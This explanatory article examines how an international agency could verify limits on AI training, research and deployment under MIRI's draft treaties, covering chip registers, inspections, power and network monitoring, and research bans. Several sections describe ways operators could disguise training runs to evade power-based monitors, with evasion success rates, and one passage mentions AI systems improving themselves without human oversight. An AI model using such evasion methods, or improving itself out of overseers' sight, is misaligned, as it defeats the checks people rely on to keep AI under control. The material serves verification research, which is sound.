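# Verifying international limits on AI research, development and deployment: shared intelligence and inspections

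## What would an international AI agency have to verify?

An international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement in which states promise to restrict the development, study or use of the most capable AI systems. None is in force, but researchers have drafted several since 2023. The more detailed drafts give an international agency much of the work of verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement. The most similar existing agencies are the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

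A limit can apply to development (making new AI models), research (looking for better ways to make them) or deployment (using finished ones). Inspectors would find limits on development much easier to verify than limits on research or deployment because of how AI models are made.

### Training, inference and chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. Training sets the weights by running the model over huge amounts of data and adjusting them slightly each time. The long first stage is called pre-training. Later rounds, called post-training, fit the model to particular tasks or standards of behaviour. Running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference.

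Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, so researchers measure the size of a training run by its number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that regulators increasingly use this count to identify models of potential concern, because more FLOP in training has generally meant a more capable model. The arithmetic runs on specialised AI chips. Treaty drafters measure the capacity of these chips against NVIDIA's H100, a common chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A set of chips as fast as 50 H100s has a capacity of 50 H100-equivalents, whoever made them.

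Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many AI chips working together. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, needs perhaps 10,000 or 100,000. Few companies can supply them, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws around 10 megawatts and needs enough cooling equipment for satellites to detect. Computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a description that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) takes from earlier work.

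Ideas have none of these properties. People can share a better training method in a short document or carry it in their memory. A finished model is nearly as portable. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### The MIRI drafts and their thresholds

The most detailed designs come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. MIRI's first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would set up an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to do the verification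 itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by four members of MIRI's technical governance team, reworks that draft into an agreement led by the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would coordinate verification, and the two countries would also verify independently. The drafts share most of their text and all of their main numbers, which the drafters describe as best guesses.

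Both drafts ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report the run before it starts, hand over the code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency can order a pause in the run if it sees worrying capabilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking permission.

A separate ban covers post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training here includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. The drafters added this ban because developers have already released the weights of many strong models. Nobody can recall those copies, but a treaty can still forbid large improvements to them.

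Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. Nobody knows how many operations would make a model dangerous either, so they set the threshold for the ban low to allow for error and for better algorithms.

The table shows how long two sets of chips would need to reach each level. It extends a calculation by Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed.

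| Training compute | What it marks | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Reporting and monitoring begin | 7 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 10 weeks | 3 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 20 years | 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 | 200 years | 4 months |

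The drafts also set the hardware threshold at sixteen H100s. Any larger set is a "covered chip cluster", which its owner must keep in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly the scale of a well-funded university laboratory. The last column shows why the drafts call for continuous monitoring of large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could pass the ban's threshold in little more than a day, so a monthly visit would prove very little.

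In 2025, Scher and colleagues described 10^24 as slightly under the scale of models near the state of the art, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24. The largest models were already well beyond that. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 estimates that about 30 models were above 10^25 as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4.

The best evidence for 2026 comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose chief science officer published its figures on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. A model just under 10^26 FLOP could still have used up to a hundred times the compute that MIRI's limit allows.

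The figure still worried some supporters of compute-based agreements. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for them, because if frontier results take less hardware, unmonitored chips will be enough sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models could have used more, since the wording was only "most". Nesov is right about the wording, but the worry stands, because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At threefold, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in a little over four years. At sixtyfold, the same drop would take a little over one year.

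Scher and colleagues published the paper again in July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. The thresholds and the 2025 models used for comparison are unchanged. The main addition is a passage on a statement from late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The proceedings leave out the appendices, so the treaty text appears only in the 2025 version. Scher and colleagues still write that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

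### What a violation would look like

A training run violates the limit on development if it is too large or if it should have been reported and was not. A developer could disguise such a run as ordinary inference in a declared data centre, carry it out in an undeclared building, or split it across many clusters, each too small for the rules to cover.

The limit on research is meant to keep new methods from undermining the limit on development. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Both drafts therefore restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose systems, on training across scattered hardware, and on more efficient AI chips. They don't restrict medical, industrial and other narrow applications. Research that is forbidden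 or supervised is called restricted research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deliberately leaves its exact scope for negotiators to decide.

A violation of limits on research might be a dozen people testing a new algorithm on a few chips, or an engineer teaching a banned technique to colleagues abroad. Inspectors would see little physical evidence of either, so they would have to focus on the people with the skills to contribute. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them.

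The MIRI drafts rely least on limits to deployment. They forbid deploying superintelligence but let people keep running existing models, because the drafters judged in August 2025 that those models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. If a model could, the agency would have to monitor inference too. A violation would then be running a forbidden model, or using a permitted one for forbidden work such as designing its successor.

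Barnett, who also co-wrote the November draft, warns that this may be prohibitively difficult. A few chips can run a model that took many thousands to train, and no state could convince its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The judgement of August 2025 is also quickly becoming outdated. By December 2026, Kaplan was writing about how to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, which he treated as a problem for the companies to deal with now.

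### Halts and weaker bargains

MIRI proposes a halt, possibly for decades, but states could agree to much less. MIRI sketches a path to adoption in which the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would track AI hardware at home. In the next stage, they would tell each other in advance about major training runs, without agreeing to limit training. An agency verifying that agreement would only need to know whether each side had reported all its major runs.

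Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Public AI safety institutes would examine each model above a compute threshold during its development, and states would have to pause work on any that posed unacceptable risk. Inspectors would have to test models for risk as well as count chips, but Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive.

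Other proposals start with the companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that each laboratory adopt common limits tied to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and pass each limit only once it can understand and monitor its systems well enough. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing and move much of it out of capabilities research, which in their example falls from 66 to 20 per cent of the total. They argue that determined cheaters could get around the basic log, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

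Barnett argues that a state that wants high assurance that its rivals have slowed down needs largely the same verification measures as one that wants assurance that they have stopped. A weaker agreement therefore does not always require less verification, though governments can reduce it by accepting less certainty.

The cost of monitoring also affects how long a deal can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers. The pause holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout (an attempt to build a prohibited system before others can stop it) costs neither side more than it gains from cooperating. As the supply of computing power grows, a side that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to react. In Gan's worked example, cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides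 and cheaper monitoring extend that to month 31.8 at most. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they raise doubts about a halt meant to last decades. The November draft partly addresses this with a power to cap the yearly production of AI chips.

Whether a halt is worth having is a separate dispute. Its supporters argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and that delay lets chips and algorithms spread until no one could enforce a halt. Opponents point to the benefits the world would give up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also fears that abstaining would leave the technology to authoritarian powers, so he wants to slow down rather than stop. Scher and colleagues themselves list lost benefits,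 costs to industry, the end of the American lead, leaks of secrets through inspection and some risk of authoritarian abuse, but accept these as the lesser danger. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals would eventually end the restrictions because of the benefits forgone.

### Four sources of evidence

Under either MIRI draft, the agency would begin with states' declarations. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would submit a register of its covered chip clusters, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days, and would also report planned training runs in the monitored range.

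Monitoring declared sites would test those statements. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show whether the chips are at their registered locations and being used as their owners claim. Auditors inside selected research organisations and interviews with researchers would similarly test compliance with the limits on research.

Neither of these covers a site that a state has left off its register. To find such sites, the agency would depend on intelligence that member states gather through national technical means (their own satellites, signals interception and other remote methods) and on reports from engineers, officials or suppliers, who inform at some risk to themselves. An Information Consolidation division would receive and protect this material.

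When such evidence points to a particular place, the agency can seek a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. Under the first draft, the state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in after a majority of the agency's governing council approved the visit.

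## How would it count declared AI chips and check what they are used for?

Most of the agency's daily work would concern chips that states have declared. It would need to know how many there are, where they are, and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden purpose. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues gives detailed rules for counting chips but looser rules for checking their use. Most of the experiments relevant to checking use date from the second half of 2026.

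### The register

Each entry in the register is a covered chip cluster. A set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s is a covered cluster if the chips share a location, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips work together on one task. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so nobody falls under the rule just by being online.

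The drafters compare chips of different makes by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, and the limit is 16 times that score. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed it, as does a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips or a single GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized NVIDIA server.

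The choice of 16 follows from the training thresholds. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so at half its peak speed it still delivers about 990 trillion operations per second, and 16 deliver 1.58 × 10^16. The times to the reporting level and to the ban are:

- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

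The draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not reduce the total by using numbers with fewer bits.

The 16-chip threshold gives weaker protection against post-training, which has a lower limit that 16 chips would pass in ten weeks. Scher and colleagues leave open the option of reducing the threshold to eight chips. They expect even 16 to be hard to enforce, because small clusters are much harder to find than large ones.

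Each state would have 120 days to submit the register, find its covered clusters and move them into declared facilities. The register includes the connections between chips, which affect how large a job they can do together. A state may not split up a cluster to get below the threshold, or spread its chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor. The drafters suggest that every site should be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

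Owners would keep ownership of their chips. Chips in a large data centre could stay there once it had monitoring equipment. A university with 40 H100s would probably have to send them to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Between the 90-day updates, states would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad. The agency would have to approve the move, and its inspectors could watch it. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. Otherwise a state could write off a thousand chips as defective and repair them elsewhere.

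### Deadlines by size

An appendix to the draft sets out a staged timetable that starts with the largest clusters. The last column of the table shows how long the smallest cluster in each row would take to reach the level at which training is banned, under the assumptions above.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
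| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match the time each size of cluster would need to break the rule, but they work less well for clusters near the top of a band. A site with 9,000 H100s could wait until day 10 and complete about seven forbidden runs by then. Scher and colleagues hope to reduce this risk by having governments track every domestic cluster above 1,000 H100s before the agreement takes effect.

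On the first day, national and international staff would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone removing chips. Over the next ten days, authorities would go through server vendors' records and interview the people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, they would be moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into secured facilities, with international inspectors accompanying the larger shipments.

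The treaty text gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Negotiators would have to choose between the two deadlines. Two years is more realistic for finding small clusters, but as Scher and colleagues admit, a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

### Tracking chips from the factory

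The agency would need a total chip count to compare with what owners declare. Chip designers such as NVIDIA and Huawei, and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, have records of their buyers. National authorities could check these records against the declared clusters, and international inspectors could check a sample. Scher and colleagues expect this to help even against secret government projects, because those projects probably bought their chips through a traceable channel.

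Public information already accounts for most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. An agency with access to sales records should do better, but it would need to do much better, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s would be only 0.05 per cent of a stock that size. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to count, because their owners have good reason not to declare them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

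New chips are easier to track than old ones. Inspectors would follow them from the manufacture of the processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared cluster. Any factory that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run, although China is building its own supply chain. Inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

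Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. The rules for chip-making equipment would be stricter, and even a sale between members would need the consensus of the Executive Council. This is because a chip is useful for only a few years, but a state that joined, built factories and then withdrew could keep making chips for much longer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, also recommends tracking chips over searching for data centres, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. To confirm where chips are, inspectors can visit and count them, which they could start doing immediately. A chip can also answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. This remote method depends on a secret cryptographic key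 inside each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the answer from another location, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips are secure enough.

### Inspectors, cameras and seals

After counting the chips, the agency would have to check their use. The draft provides for continuous verification at every declared cluster, and human inspectors are the most readily available way to do it. They can compare serial numbers with the register and confirm that a machine is off. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site, check that the code used only permitted techniques, and then approve the run in writing.

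Cameras and seals would show whether anyone had moved or opened the equipment between inspections. Both are well established in nuclear facilities, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. The United States also keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

None of this shows what a chip is computing, because a server looks the same from outside whether it is running a model for customers or training a new one. Inspectors can, however, verify that a server is doing nothing. If the agency could not be sure enough how an owner was using the hardware, the draft would require the owner to switch it off and let the agency confirm that it stayed off.

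Koopmanschap and Barten put great weight on this last resort. They conclude that states can prevent violations at declared sites even if every more sophisticated method fails, because once the chips are together in a known building, the operator can cut their power from a single point. They consider only technical feasibility. A government whose banks or hospitals relied on the data centre would be reluctant to shut it down over an inconclusive reading, so the better methods still matter a great deal.

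### Power measurements

Training leaves a physical trace because it involves more steps than inference. Both include a forward pass, in which the model processes an input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then an update that applies the changes. In a large cluster, the chips also pause after each round to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

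*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. It added that nobody had systematically tested whether classifiers could recognise deliberately disguised work. Researchers have since published several such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into NVIDIA chips, which report measurements such as power, temperature and memory use, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They collected readings once a second from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They also devised 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested the classifier on each family without first showing it examples of that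 family. It recognised most of them, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest. The method also depends on accurate readings, and the operator controls the software that reports them, so the chips would need extra hardware to prevent tampering.

An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, mainly because the weight update in training causes a brief dip in power. The most effective disguise was to train only a small set of added weights and spend most of the time on inference. Their improved classifier detected this between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent of the time once they added a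 rule for detecting the dip. Disguising training also slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the current while the chip does its declared work, then flags anything that looks different. On one H200, this method caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occurred on many chips together.

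The initial recording is also a weak point. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's sensitivity, the monitor completely missed one kind of disguised training. It still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would need firm control of the machine during the recording.

A single meter for the whole building would be simpler than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea by looking for the once-a-second rhythm in simulated readings from such a meter. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per round succeeded. It concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still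 caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale trials, a developer who used this trick needed roughly two to four times as much computing to get an equally good model. These results are encouraging but need confirmation at a real data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

Power readings are much less informative about how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a limit on the hidden work that a meter could miss. Ignoring variation in idle power, and measuring hidden work as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity, the limit is:

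hidden work ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work occupies, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. An operator can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for something else. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, but this is a weak constraint because the chip can do simpler operations faster. A chip that spends half its time on declared 16-bit work could do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

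On A100 chips, an older NVIDIA model, the worst-case limit was 1.16, so the meter could not rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire declared capacity. An actual schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity. Further restrictions, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work under known conditions, reduced the limit to 0.059. Even 0.059 is loose by MIRI's standards. If the same fraction applied to 10,000 H100s, the meter could miss the equivalent of 590 chips, which at full speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. An agency could therefore use power readings to recognise training, but it would need other evidence to measure how large the training was.

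### Network traffic and limits on bandwidth

When many chips train one model, they must constantly send each other their proposed changes to the weights. Answering a question requires far less communication, since only text goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart propose to use this difference by limiting bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but very slow links to everything else. These chips could run a chatbot but not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the code, and Scher and Thiergart think small modifications to existing equipment would be enough.

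This method suits limits on the very largest models better than MIRI's thresholds, because a group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP on its own in about three months. The agency would have to make the groups smaller or combine the method with other checks. Better techniques for training over slow connections would weaken the method further, which is one reason the drafts restrict research into them.

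Inspectors could also keep a record of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that computes short digital fingerprints, or hashes, of this data. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier can pick a fingerprint and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. If the operator had altered the data, the fingerprint would no longer match.

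The verifier could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The device also rewrites packet headers and adjusts message timing, so operators cannot use either to smuggle out information.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it harder to get a model from a forbidden training run, or anything the model produced, out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying out the weights on a drive.

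### Rerunning declared work

An operator could declare exactly what its chips did, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier would choose some of these intervals, repeat the work on separate computers and check whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart describe how the verifier could then add up the chip-hours that the confirmed work required, subtract them from the total available, and check whether enough remain for a violation.

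Rerunning work can show that a declaration is true but not that it is complete, so the verifier also needs a reliable estimate of total activity, and power readings provide only a rough one. Repeated AI computations do not always give identical results, which leaves some room for false claims. Above all, the checking requires computers that both sides trust, shared infrastructure that Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The operator fears that these computers will leak its models, and the verifier fears that the operator has rigged them.

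### Mechanisms inside the chips

AI chips could securely record their own activity, block unapproved software, or stop working unless an authority renewed their licence. These methods could give the most precise information. Some recent chips already include confidential computing, which protects data during a calculation and can prove to an outsider which program ran.

Such features are hard to secure against the state that owns the chips. Scher and colleagues expect good versions to take two to five years to develop, but think weaker ones are possible in months. Manufacturers would then need to replace or modify existing chips. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate secure processor attached to each chip, inside a case that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to chips already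 in use.

### How three surveys combine the methods

Three long surveys from 2024 and 2025 assess how these methods would work together. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. States could verify many agreements very soon if they were willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, though this would put commercial and military secrets at greater risk.

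Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One uses features built into the chips, another uses external taps on the network, and a third combines external sensors with reruns of declared work. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. They warn that states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers are available sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be.

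In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and efficient training across many sites. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They prefer external devices to new features inside chips because engineers might build and install the devices within months, while nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Under their plan, the parties would also have to build and guard a neutral data centre together to run checks on secret material.

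The surveys disagree about how much to rely on evidence from staff. Harack and colleagues consider it too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, and would use it alongside technical checks. Baker and colleagues are more willing to count it as an independent layer of verification. The difference matters most in the early years, when an agency would have inspectors and informants but few proven devices.

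The six-layer plan is also meant for a larger scale. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, which is ten times MIRI's threshold for a ban and a thousand times its threshold for reporting. Their conclusions therefore give only limited support to a rule that begins at 16 chips.

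The 2026 experiments have strengthened the case for external sensors, which were largely untested against cheating when these surveys appeared, but the evidence still comes mostly from single chips and simulations. An agency set up soon would have to rely on inspectors, seals, restrictive wiring and the power switch, and add the newer methods as they were shown to work.

### Checking deployment

Limits on deployment are harder to verify because permitted and forbidden inference look alike. A model performs the same kind of arithmetic whether it is writing a poem or designing a better training method. Power meters and bandwidth limits may show that a chip is running inference, but not what the inference is for.

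The agency could instead check which model was running. It would approve certain models, record a fingerprint of each model's weights, and use confidential computing to confirm that the chips had loaded only approved weights. This would work for a rule that allowed or banned a model for all purposes. It would depend on the security of the chips, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

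If a rule allowed a model to be used only for some purposes, someone would have to examine what people asked it to do. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough the scanning is. Random checks are of limited use against rare violations. If one exchange in a million concerned forbidden research, the 3,200 checks in the example above would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one.

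Scher and Thiergart suggested two other approaches. States could keep a model's weights inside a closely guarded data centre, so that inspectors would know where every copy was running. Developers could also train models to refuse to help break international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

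The November draft largely avoids these problems by letting people use existing models freely. This relies on an assumption, made in August 2025, that those models could do little AI research. That assumption was no longer a sound basis for a treaty by late 2026, when Kaplan was already treating self-improving AI as a present problem. The "existing models" would be whatever models exist when the agreement takes effect, and models have become far more capable since August 2025.

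Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to check. A laboratory can put a new model to work on its own research without releasing it, so outsiders may not know what it can do. The register would still cover the chips, but a record of traffic at the edge of the data centre might reveal little, because the model could read code, write code and store the results without sending much out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device mainly for services with outside customers. To monitor internal use, inspectors would need further taps between the machines inside the data centre.

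Detecting training would help somewhat, because an AI researcher has to test its ideas, and many of the tests are training runs. But small runs are legal under the compute thresholds. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete one just below 10^22 FLOP every 17 minutes, or about 85 a day, without having to report any of them. The agency could therefore detect training without knowing whether it was part of forbidden research.

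Another gap is that someone could run one of the top openly released models on chips that the draft does not require anyone to declare. The weights of these models take up about one terabyte, and sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold 1.28 terabytes. The 16-chip threshold therefore does little to limit inference, though it does make forbidden training slow.

If the agency could not verify inference at declared sites, the draft's general rule would require owners to switch off the hardware. That could shut down the ordinary AI services that Scher and colleagues wanted to preserve, partly to give states a reason to join.

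## How could a ban on AI research be verified?

A fixed limit on computing would weaken every year as developers found better methods and data. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the limit from weakening.

### How better methods weaken a compute limit

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a training run of C FLOP after t years matches a run of C × r^t FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues assume that r is 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of about 6, based on 1,324 scores from 38 tests, which it uses to place 179 models on a single scale of ability.

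The table applies both rates to a run at the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

| Years after the start | Equivalent run at threefold a year | Equivalent run at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

At the faster rate, a training run just under the limit would after three years match one larger than those behind most of the Claude models of 2026. The agency could lower the limit, but to hold ability constant for three years at sixfold a year, it would have to ban runs above 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the level at which the drafts begin to require reports. The hardware threshold would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one even at threefold a year. Scher and colleagues fear that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone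 could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the threefold figure is too low. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the pretraining loss OpenAI has published for 13 of its models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so not all of that change is algorithmic. Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

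Magic, a smaller company, gives a more direct example. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a model that predicted unseen text as well as the raw version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost about $500,000 and used roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around half the compute of GPT-3. Sixteen undeclared H100s could perform that many operations in under four months.

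Other work suggests that progress is slower for small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Estimates based on the largest models may therefore overstate how fast a model capped at 10^24 FLOP would improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains come to only about 1.9-fold a year.

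Their result also makes a research ban harder to verify. People filter and clean text for many ordinary purposes, so inspectors would find work on training data harder to recognise than work on a new model design.

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. A discovery on the scale of the transformer could undo years of work on setting thresholds, with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that chip monitoring would miss it.

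### What the ban would cover

The two drafts differ in how much they restrict. The first, which accompanied *If Anyone Builds It*, covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Read literally, that includes making an existing chatbot cheaper to run. The first draft also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft covers only work that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence or undermine verification. It adds qualifiers such as "significantly" and "dramatically", which would allow more harmless research but give negotiators and lawyers more wording to dispute.

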